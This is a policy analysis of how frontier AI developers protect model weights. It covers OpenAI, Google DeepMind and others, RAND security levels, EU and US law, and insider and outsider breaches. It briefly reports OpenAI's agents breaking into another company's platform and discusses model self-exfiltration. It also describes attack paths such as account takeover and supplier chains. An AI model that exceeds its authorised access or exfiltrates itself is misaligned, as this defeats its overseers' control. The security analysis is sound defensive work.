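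OpenAI had already begun tightening its research systems after its own agents broke into another company's platform in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the work. Engineers removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights, and separated risky workloads from the internet so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach it. This resembles RAND's idea of independent layers, although OpenAI applied it to research workloads and did not claim to protect every copy of the weights this way. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

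In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Customers got the model two days later.

Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how one reads "specified". Some Astra training and testing continued in August because it already met the new requirements. That complied with the rule if those requirements were the Critical standard. But OpenAI's announcements list measures without setting out a standard, so outsiders cannot check the controls against one. OpenAI did delay valuable work, at what it called great cost, which suggests that it takes the framework seriously.

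By May 2026, the compliance document already described weights as encrypted in storage and in transit. Three months later, OpenAI presented encryption of Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, as one of its new protections. OpenAI's announcements don't make clear what was new about it. The new encryption may be stronger, or it may cover checkpoints in research clusters that the old practice had missed. If the second explanation is right, some copies of earlier models lacked a protection that RAND expects at SL1.

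A larger gap is in the case for release. OpenAI names two routes to severe harm that its safeguards have to block, malicious users and the model acting without authorisation, but doesn't include theft. Theft leads to the same harm as misuse, with fewer obstacles, because a stolen copy of Astra would run without OpenAI's safeguards. The Preparedness Framework calls for an internal report that matches each route to harm with security controls, so OpenAI may have assessed theft without publishing the result. The system card describes OpenAI's controls on weights in general terms, including programmes for threat intelligence and insider risk, and restrictions on outbound data.

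### The recorder behind the television

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined the company in July 2025 and worked on its product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. The account below is the prosecution's and has not been tested at trial.

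Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the US Attorney's press release. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI estimated that it had been installed about two days earlier. Security cameras allegedly showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, he allegedly left a bag in another room, where security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder.

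Prosecutors also allege that before 28 September he repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. A November Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), reported further allegations. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He also allegedly kept in regular touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI venture about to start there. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgement.

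The public allegations are compatible with either an insider acting alone or an agent whom a state recruited or placed. The reported charge does not include working for a government, and a job offer from a royal is not the same as an order from an intelligence service. On RAND's scale, a lone insider belongs to OC3, which SL3 should stop, while SL4 is meant to stop a state's agent.

If the account is accurate, OpenAI did fairly well to find the device within about two days. RAND's example for SL3 is a monthly sweep, so OpenAI was doing better than that if a routine search turned up the recorder. If someone noticed it by chance, the quick discovery says little about OpenAI's security. It is less reassuring that the engineer allegedly got into the room five days after the discovery. Either the lock didn't stop him or OpenAI was waiting to see who came back.

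The alleged use of the AI tool is probably the most useful detail for other companies. Employees once had to know which folder to open or which colleague to ask, but they can now ask an assistant that searches everything their account can access. This makes broad access rights more dangerous. The employee's questions also leave a written record of what they wanted to know, and prosecutors are now relying on such a record.

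None of this demonstrably brought anyone closer to obtaining a model. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, TechSpot reported in October. Prosecutors believe the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A microphone can't copy the terabytes of numbers that make up a model's weights, but it can pick up research plans or the names of people with access to important systems.

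### Years of warnings

Former employees told Reuters that the recorder didn't surprise them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the news agency that employees' warnings began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to top executives and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the technology fairly easily.

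Their main example was OpenAI's code, most of which the company kept in one shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in the messaging service Slack. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now read through it all.

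The number of people with access matters a great deal here. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would pass on secrets. If 1,000 people can read the code, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The chance is about 5 percent with 50 people, which is RAND's cap for staff who work freely with weights on an isolated network. These numbers are only illustrative, since OpenAI's frameworks don't give the number of people with access to the code or the weights.

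An outsider who takes over an employee's account can see whatever that employee can see. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, September 2026) describes how researchers from the security startup Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the company's internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. They took over employees' ChatGPT accounts on the way, proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped without reading the rest. The employees' worry about outsiders was therefore realistic.

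OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo excludes some of its code, as well as critical details of its models such as the weights. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states.

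OpenAI's reply is plausible, because weights are far too large for an ordinary code repository, but it addresses only part of the concern. A thief who has the weights still needs the architecture, which code can reveal. Code may also show where copies of the weights are stored and which programs protect them. RAND's scoring already counts getting closer to the weights as a success, so seeing such code could count. OpenAI's answer doesn't make clear whether the monorepo contains it.

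### Speed and the turn of August 2026

The claim that leaders put speed first is supported by a named source and by emails, not only by anonymous recollections. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails, sent months before the agent incidents of July, in which two employees told top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time.

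These emails concern the danger from models being tested and contain little about theft. But they show how executives weighed a specific security warning against a release date, and it would be a little surprising if they had weighed warnings about theft very differently. Still, reporters hear mostly from employees whose warnings were ignored, because those whose concerns led to a quiet fix have less reason to call.

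OpenAI changed course in the summer. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said that in August he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that is right, the shift was very large and implies that OpenAI thought much work remained. The timing suggests that the July incidents and Astra's abilities prompted the change more than years of memos did. But production engineers aren't the specialists in state hackers recommended in RAND's SL4 benchmark.

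OpenAI announced a further security sprint on 2 November, a day before the Reuters investigation appeared, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems are to work with OpenAI's teams and models.

### The 2023 break-in and the question of leaks

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign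 government.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers over alleged leaks. A leak could be anything from talking to a journalist to giving secrets to a rival, so the dismissals alone don't establish that anything valuable got out.

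In any programme against insiders, the monitoring that might catch a spy also catches an employee who tells outsiders that security is poor. The Preparedness Framework gives staff an internal channel for raising concerns about violations, but the people who spoke to Reuters described employees who had gone to the board and come away dissatisfied. If employees can't speak to outsiders either, the public will learn about weaknesses mainly from break-ins.

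### What reached outsiders, and what may not have

The evidence that OpenAI's secrets have been poorly protected is fairly strong because it comes from several independent sources. An intruder read employees' technical discussions in 2023, five people described code that too many colleagues could open, and Hacktron reached that code from outside. The recorder, if the allegations are true, was another attempt to collect what people at OpenAI know. RAND's separate scale for algorithmic insights suits most of this evidence better than SL1 to SL5. The evidence also matters for automated AI research, since a rival that learns OpenAI's methods could train a comparable model without obtaining OpenAI's weights.

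The public has little evidence of how well OpenAI protects its weights besides the company's own statements. If OpenAI protects its code poorly, it is somewhat more likely to protect its weights poorly too, since the same executives set priorities for both. But a company can protect its weights well and its other secrets poorly, because a few terabytes on known servers are much easier to monitor than the conversations of a large staff.

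The value of "no sign of access" depends on how likely OpenAI would be to notice a theft. If the chance of a theft was $p$ before anyone looked, and OpenAI would detect one with probability $d$, the chance that a theft happened although nobody saw a sign of it is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

If $p$ were 10 percent, a purely illustrative figure, and OpenAI would notice nine thefts in ten, the absence of signs would lower $p$ to about 1 percent. If OpenAI would notice only two in ten, $p$ would still be about 8 percent. The Astra system card mentions detection built specifically for weight exfiltration, which should raise $d$, but by an unknown amount. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes the kind of test that would measure $d$, in which people try to smuggle the weights out.

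## Security promises of Google DeepMind and other developers, and the law

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind names RAND security levels in its safety policy. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) matches each dangerous ability with a security level for models that have it, up to SL4 for a model that fully automates AI research. But the company calls these levels recommendations to the whole field and leaves itself room to use weaker security. Other American developers promise less or make vaguer promises, and the law mostly requires developers to describe their protection rather than meet a specific level.

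### How Google matches abilities to levels

Google DeepMind's framework is voluntary and dates from May 2024. The newest version the company listed in July was 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, the lowest levels of ability at which a model could lead to severe harm without added protection. Google tests new models before their first outside release. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the Critical Capability Levels because a model might reach one of those levels before the next round of tests.

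Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for the three critical levels that concern misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Google created this level by adding measures to RAND's SL2, such as an insider-risk team, background checks and a round-the-clock search for intruders, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts this as one of the update's two main changes.

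These are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, so it isn't obvious why Google needed an extra level. The best clue is a footnote listing measures Google might add at SL3 to prevent anyone from acting alone, harden the infrastructure and keep data from leaving. These sound like two-party control and egress limits. A system at SL2+ could therefore have a good insider programme and still let a single engineer reach the weights.

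Google's reason for stopping at SL2+ for models that could help with weapons is close to Anthropic's. Google argues that the groups that would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, Google concedes that states might want such a model, but it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. This reasoning is weaker, because defenders need time to adapt and a state could use a stolen model straight away.

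Google follows the goals of each RAND level rather than RAND's lists of measures. This is a fair reading of RAND, whose researchers called those lists preliminary. Under this approach, Google could consider itself at SL3 without, for example, limiting the number of people who can work freely with the weights to 50.

### SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for automation

Google DeepMind sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for such a model. A model reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind then recommends SL4, which might include isolating the weights and strengthening security at data centres.

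Google says it does not go above SL3 at the first threshold because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into the company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that the thief takes only the weights. A thief who also takes the code for those workflows, which is much smaller than the weights and usually open to more employees, gets most of the benefit.

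Also, a model crosses the first threshold only after it has sped up progress, and by then its weights have been valuable for some time. Google doesn't define "substantially". METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and a similar finding at Google would presumably count.

The second threshold is close to Hobbhahn's trigger for SL4, an AI that can replace a top researcher. It is stricter about cost than Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times the cost of the human staff. A model that did the researchers' work at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's, even though a rival state might pay that much for a research staff it could expand at will.

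As with Anthropic's recommendation, SL4 would probably not stop a state that made stealing this particular model a top priority. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) supports this concern, noting that most of the company's risk scenarios for automated AI research involve well-resourced attackers.

The framework at least covers theft by the model itself (self-exfiltration). Google writes that the same security measures protect against it, but acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for this case.

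### Room to settle for less

Google writes that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and that its recommended levels will do little good unless every developer applies them. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2026. But Google's own rule is looser than this suggests, because it can continue to develop and release a model past either research threshold if the weights have the recommended security, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate".

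Google considers security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar capabilities. If three developers with this rule automated AI research in the same few months, all with security around SL3, each could cite the other two and none would have to move to SL4. The rule makes some sense for weapons risks, because securing one model helps little if an equally dangerous one is easy to steal. For automated research, however, it removes the pressure to improve security when that pressure matters most.

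Google could also judge that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google makes both judgements internally, and the framework doesn't require an outside body to confirm them. If a model at a critical level poses a serious risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with, the company "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities.

### Google's reports on its models

Google's published findings concern whether its models need these security levels. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached none of the critical levels. It did better than earlier Gemini models on tests of AI research, but its overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold". Nearly a year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's research from end to end, and that it was automating some components of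 the work while humans remained involved.

The framework recommends SL3 or SL4 on research grounds only once a model crosses a research threshold. Google doesn't think it has built such a model, and it doesn't claim in either finding that Gemini's weights already have that protection. Google does write that its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum. That is plausible, because it has run some of the world's most attacked computer systems for decades and trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, whereas Anthropic has to rely on cloud companies that might also be its rivals. But a company as large as Google also has more employees and systems through which someone might reach the weights.

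Google's finding on acceleration also differs from what METR found at Anthropic in the same month. Google may be behind Anthropic in using AI for research, or it may measure the effect differently. If only the measurement differs, Google could have reached its SL3 threshold without declaring it.

### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in 2025 that eleven developers, including xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had policies that covered the security of model weights. This coverage can be as short as one sentence. The table compares Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, all from February 2025, with xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025.

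| Developer | Attackers named | Level named | Trigger | Outside check on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | A motivated attacker other than a state | None | None; xAI describes the protection as already in place | None promised |
| Meta | None; protection against hacking and exfiltration in general | None | A "High" or "Critical" risk rating | None promised |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, at "High" | None, but the wording is close to SL3 | A "High" or "Critical" rating | Internal audit only |
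| Amazon | Malicious actors in general | None | A critical capability threshold | None specific to weights |

Microsoft's promise is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. Microsoft's target for "High" models nearly matches RAND's definition of SL3, and for "Critical" models the company expects to need physical limits on bandwidth, an SL4 measure. It also admits that security practices must mature before they can protect such models. Meta promises to protect "Critical" models only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable, so it could keep its promise with weak security if strong security were too expensive.

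Microsoft and Amazon would both require special protection for a model that could automate AI research. Microsoft tracks this ability as part of "advanced autonomy", and Amazon has a threshold for it. Meta's 2025 thresholds covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under that framework, a model that could replace Meta's researchers would have needed special protection only if it also posed one of those dangers, which it probably would have.

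xAI makes the boldest claim with the least support. Stopping any motivated attacker who isn't backed by a state would take roughly SL3, and xAI wrote that its standards were already sufficient for this. It gave almost no detail that an outsider could use to check the claim.

The comparison leaves out models whose weights the developer publishes, since RAND's scale doesn't apply to them. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their best models, as Meta did with Llama. These companies still have secrets to protect, such as unreleased models and training methods.

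### The Google engineer Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an insider at one of these companies happened at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on software that made graphics chips more efficient for machine learning. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account, according to court records summarised in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The files concerned Google's own AI chips, graphics-chip systems and networking cards, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). The charges concerned these trade secrets, not model weights.

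The 2024 indictment describes a simple method. Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google did not detect any uploads until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of past work, and signed a statement that they had been deleted. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. It searched the upload history only after that, and found the earlier copying about 19 months after it began.

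In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for the benefit of China. Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions in August. Ding's startup planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform for Chinese needs, and Ding had applied to a state-sponsored talent programme. But in the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets.

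Ding's trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, far more than Ding received, so prison may deter insiders less than the maximum penalties suggest.

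On the judge's findings, Ding was an insider acting for private gain. This is an OC3 attacker, the kind that SL3 should stop, and Google's controls on documents didn't stop the copying for more than a year. It would be a mistake to conclude that Ding could have taken Gemini. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, the whole haul came to about 200 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 10{,}000$$

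times larger. At the rate at which Ding copied documents, taking such a model would last more than 9,000 years. A monitor that watches for large transfers could miss a theft like Ding's completely and still protect the weights.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models since early 2024. It alleged that Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to a personal system on 25 July, three days before he resigned. By then, according to xAI, he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleged that Li renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and that he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. It described the material as trade secrets about its AI technology and did not publicly allege that Li took Grok's weights.

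xAI says it noticed the alleged copying on 11 August, 17 days after it took place, when it reviewed logs from software meant to catch data leaving the company. That was far faster than Google, but still slow if the target had been a model. In the earlier illustration of an egress limit, a review after 17 days would have interrupted the 23-day transfer but come about two weeks after the 2.3-day transfer had finished.

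In early September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining secrets through former xAI staff. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself did anything wrong, but she allowed xAI to file an amended one. At that point, xAI's allegations against Li had not gone to trial.

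xAI published its framework on 20 August, nine days after it says it discovered the copying. In it, the company claimed that no motivated attacker short of a state could steal its critical model information. The claim may still be true if that information means only weights, but xAI's own lawsuit is evidence against it if the methods behind the model are included.

### What European law requires

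The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three laws that directly requires developers to protect their models. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

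The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who aren't backed by a state. They must then take the measures needed to reach that goal. The Code's list includes:

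- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- confidential computing while the model runs
- background checks on people who might get access
- safeguards against a model copying itself out

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The final Code's security requirements are close to SL3 as a goal, and include at least one measure, confidential computing, that RAND puts at SL4. The third draft, from March 2025, named RAND's SL3 goal as the minimum, but the final version omits that reference. This gives developers more freedom to interpret the duty. For instance, a company could define "insider" as narrowly as Anthropic does and argue that it had covered insiders.

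The Code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. It defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in a sample framework for developers by METR, 2025). Read strictly, that definition would require more than copying other companies, and Google's exception for matching its rivals would be hard to defend.

Signatories describe their security to the Commission's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary. They must also report serious breaches, including the theft of weights or a model's self-exfiltration, within five days. European officials may therefore learn a good deal about whether developers meet SL3. The duty to protect weights ends once a developer publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

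### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over $10^{26}$ calculations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying by people inside or outside the company. They may redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

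The law sets no minimum level of protection for model weights, but it requires developers to follow the framework they publish and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. Courts can therefore enforce promises that developers made voluntarily. The law also rewards vague promises, because a company that promises only "appropriate" security almost never breaks the law, as it would if it promised SL4 and fell short. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, slightly more than 1 percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

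California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a company's best model, this part of the law would not require the company to tell California until someone was killed or injured as a result.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Lawmakers revised the act to follow California's law closely, and like that law, it lets each developer decide its own level of protection.

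| Rule | What developers must disclose | What protection they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and serious incidents, to regulators | "Adequate" cybersecurity, with no level named |
| EU Code of Practice (for signatories) | Security goal and measures, to the AI Office; theft of weights within five days | Protection against insiders and non-state outsiders, through the listed measures or equivalents |
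| California, SB 53 | A public framework that covers unreleased weights; critical incidents within 15 days | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | A public framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | No fixed level |

No rule in the table requires SL4 for a model that automates AI research. The Code comes closest, because signatories must also consider other attackers they expect given the model's capabilities. If a model could replace a company's researchers, it would be hard to argue that those attackers don't include states.

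## Known intrusions and leaks by outsiders

Nobody has publicly confirmed that outsiders stole weights from a frontier developer's own systems. Outsiders have gained access to other parts of these companies. In the most recent case, the security startup Cathedral disclosed in October 2026 that it had reached salary records and internal messages at Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024, the weights of two models leaked after their developers had given copies to people outside the company.

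### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Its founders are former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a now-defunct body of the Trump administration. Its researchers were taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws if they follow certain rules. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives both companies' accounts.

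According to Anthropic, the researchers spent several days trying to break into the company's own software and failed. They then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral wrote in a draft report that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in these products, which apparently excludes the days spent on Anthropic's own software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

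Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of some user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or weights. It closed the routes they had used, notified federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

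Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the company's systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Both could be right, since researchers can open very few files and still leave steps out of their report. If Anthropic knows about undisclosed steps, its logs presumably recorded them, which is a good sign for its monitoring.

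Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the breach was. Cathedral saw a severe mismatch between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology, while Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, was alarmed at how quickly the break-in happened and worried that foreign rivals might soon be able to do what a few young founders had done.

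Anthropic and Cathedral both have an interest in how people see the breach. Anthropic needs customers and officials to trust it. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. One of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). A week after the story broke, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would work with its own teams.

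Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who probably had less at stake, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a major problem. He believed every company struggles with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. An Anthropic employee had made a similar complaint a month earlier, when he publicly resigned and criticised the company for relying on ordinary commercial software while handling dangerous technology.

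### From business systems to the weights

RAND's levels describe how well a developer protects its weights, so a break-in at the sales department doesn't by itself lower a developer's level. Sales software doesn't need to connect to the machines that store a model. To get from that software to those machines at Anthropic, a thief would have to pass the controls that the company has described since 2025, including managed devices, physical security keys and a second person's approval.

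Cathedral would have undermined Anthropic's claims far more if it had found a route from the business software to the weights. It spent several days on failed attempts and half a day on successful ones, well within the several weeks that RAND allows an OC2 attacker, although Cathedral had far more money and perhaps more skill than RAND assumes for that class. A route to the weights found that quickly would mean that Anthropic did not meet SL3 and probably did not meet SL2.

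That Cathedral didn't reach the weights is only weak evidence that they were safe. Researchers who keep their access to a minimum don't try everything a thief would. A thief in the same position could have stayed for months, read the messages and used them to prepare a second attack:

- Messages and meeting transcripts can show who works on which model, who has access to it and who approves requests.
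- Salary records and job offers can help a thief choose whom to bribe or lure away.
- Employees sometimes paste passwords or access keys into chats, although nobody has reported that Cathedral found any.

This helps with the step that two-party control leaves open, where an employee has to give a colleague a plausible reason for needing the weights. Suppose that a thief must take over a suitable account, get a second person's approval and copy the file unnoticed, and that the chances of success are 20, 5 and 30 percent. The chance of managing all three is

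$$0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.3\%$$

If the stolen messages double the first chance and quadruple the second, the result is

$$0.40 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 = 2.4\%$$

or eight times as much. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a breach that exposes no weights can still matter for their security. The separation can also fail outright. The Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's internal code in September started from a flaw in its community forum, which is about as far from the code as a company's systems go.

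Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. At the illustrative egress limit of 1 megabyte per second used earlier, a thief could copy about 86 gigabytes in a day, or 4 percent of a two-terabyte model. A same-day response would therefore stop a thief before the full model was copied, if Anthropic's monitoring works as well on the systems that hold the weights.

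It would not protect the messages, because a million messages of 500 bytes each come to 500 megabytes, which takes a little over eight minutes to copy at the same rate. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights makes the same distinction, noting that a developer's methods can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see. If the Slack messages that Cathedral reached contained technical details of advanced models, the intrusion may have exposed some of those methods. The public accounts describe the topic of the messages but not how technical they were.

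### Breaches that start at a supplier

A developer can also be exposed through suppliers it has never dealt with. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces unauthorised use of Anthropic's restricted model in 2026 to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers. Mercor was itself exposed by a breach at LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models. The LiteLLM breach allegedly stemmed from fake security credentials provided by its supplier Delve. Anthropic can set conditions for Mercor, but it would struggle to check the suppliers of Mercor's suppliers.

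The intruders could use Mythos but did not have its weights. The case is still relevant to weight security because a thief can use the same kind of chain to get an employee's login or to insert malicious code into software that runs near the model.

Criminals got closer to that kind of machine in October 2026 at Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers but isn't a frontier developer. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), Fireworks discovered on 6 October that a well-known criminal group had stolen billing information and "secrets", meaning the digital keys that let people and programs log in. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own program, and they obtained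 datasets and "other AI-related data".

Fireworks has not publicly confirmed a theft of weights, and its breaches are weak evidence about the defences of Google or OpenAI. But in the second attack, criminals rather than a state went through a cloud provider to reach a customer's AI development machines. SL3 is supposed to stop that kind of attacker. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are probably much harder to break into than that provider, but Anthropic has admitted that security varies among its providers.

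### How Llama and a Mistral model escaped

In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of its first Llama models to researchers it approved case by case. The following month, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. One user submitted a request on Meta's code page to add the link there. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called Llama the most powerful language model then available to the public.

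Meta responded that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its way of releasing the model still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta was in the worst position of all, because most of the public still had little access to the model while any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

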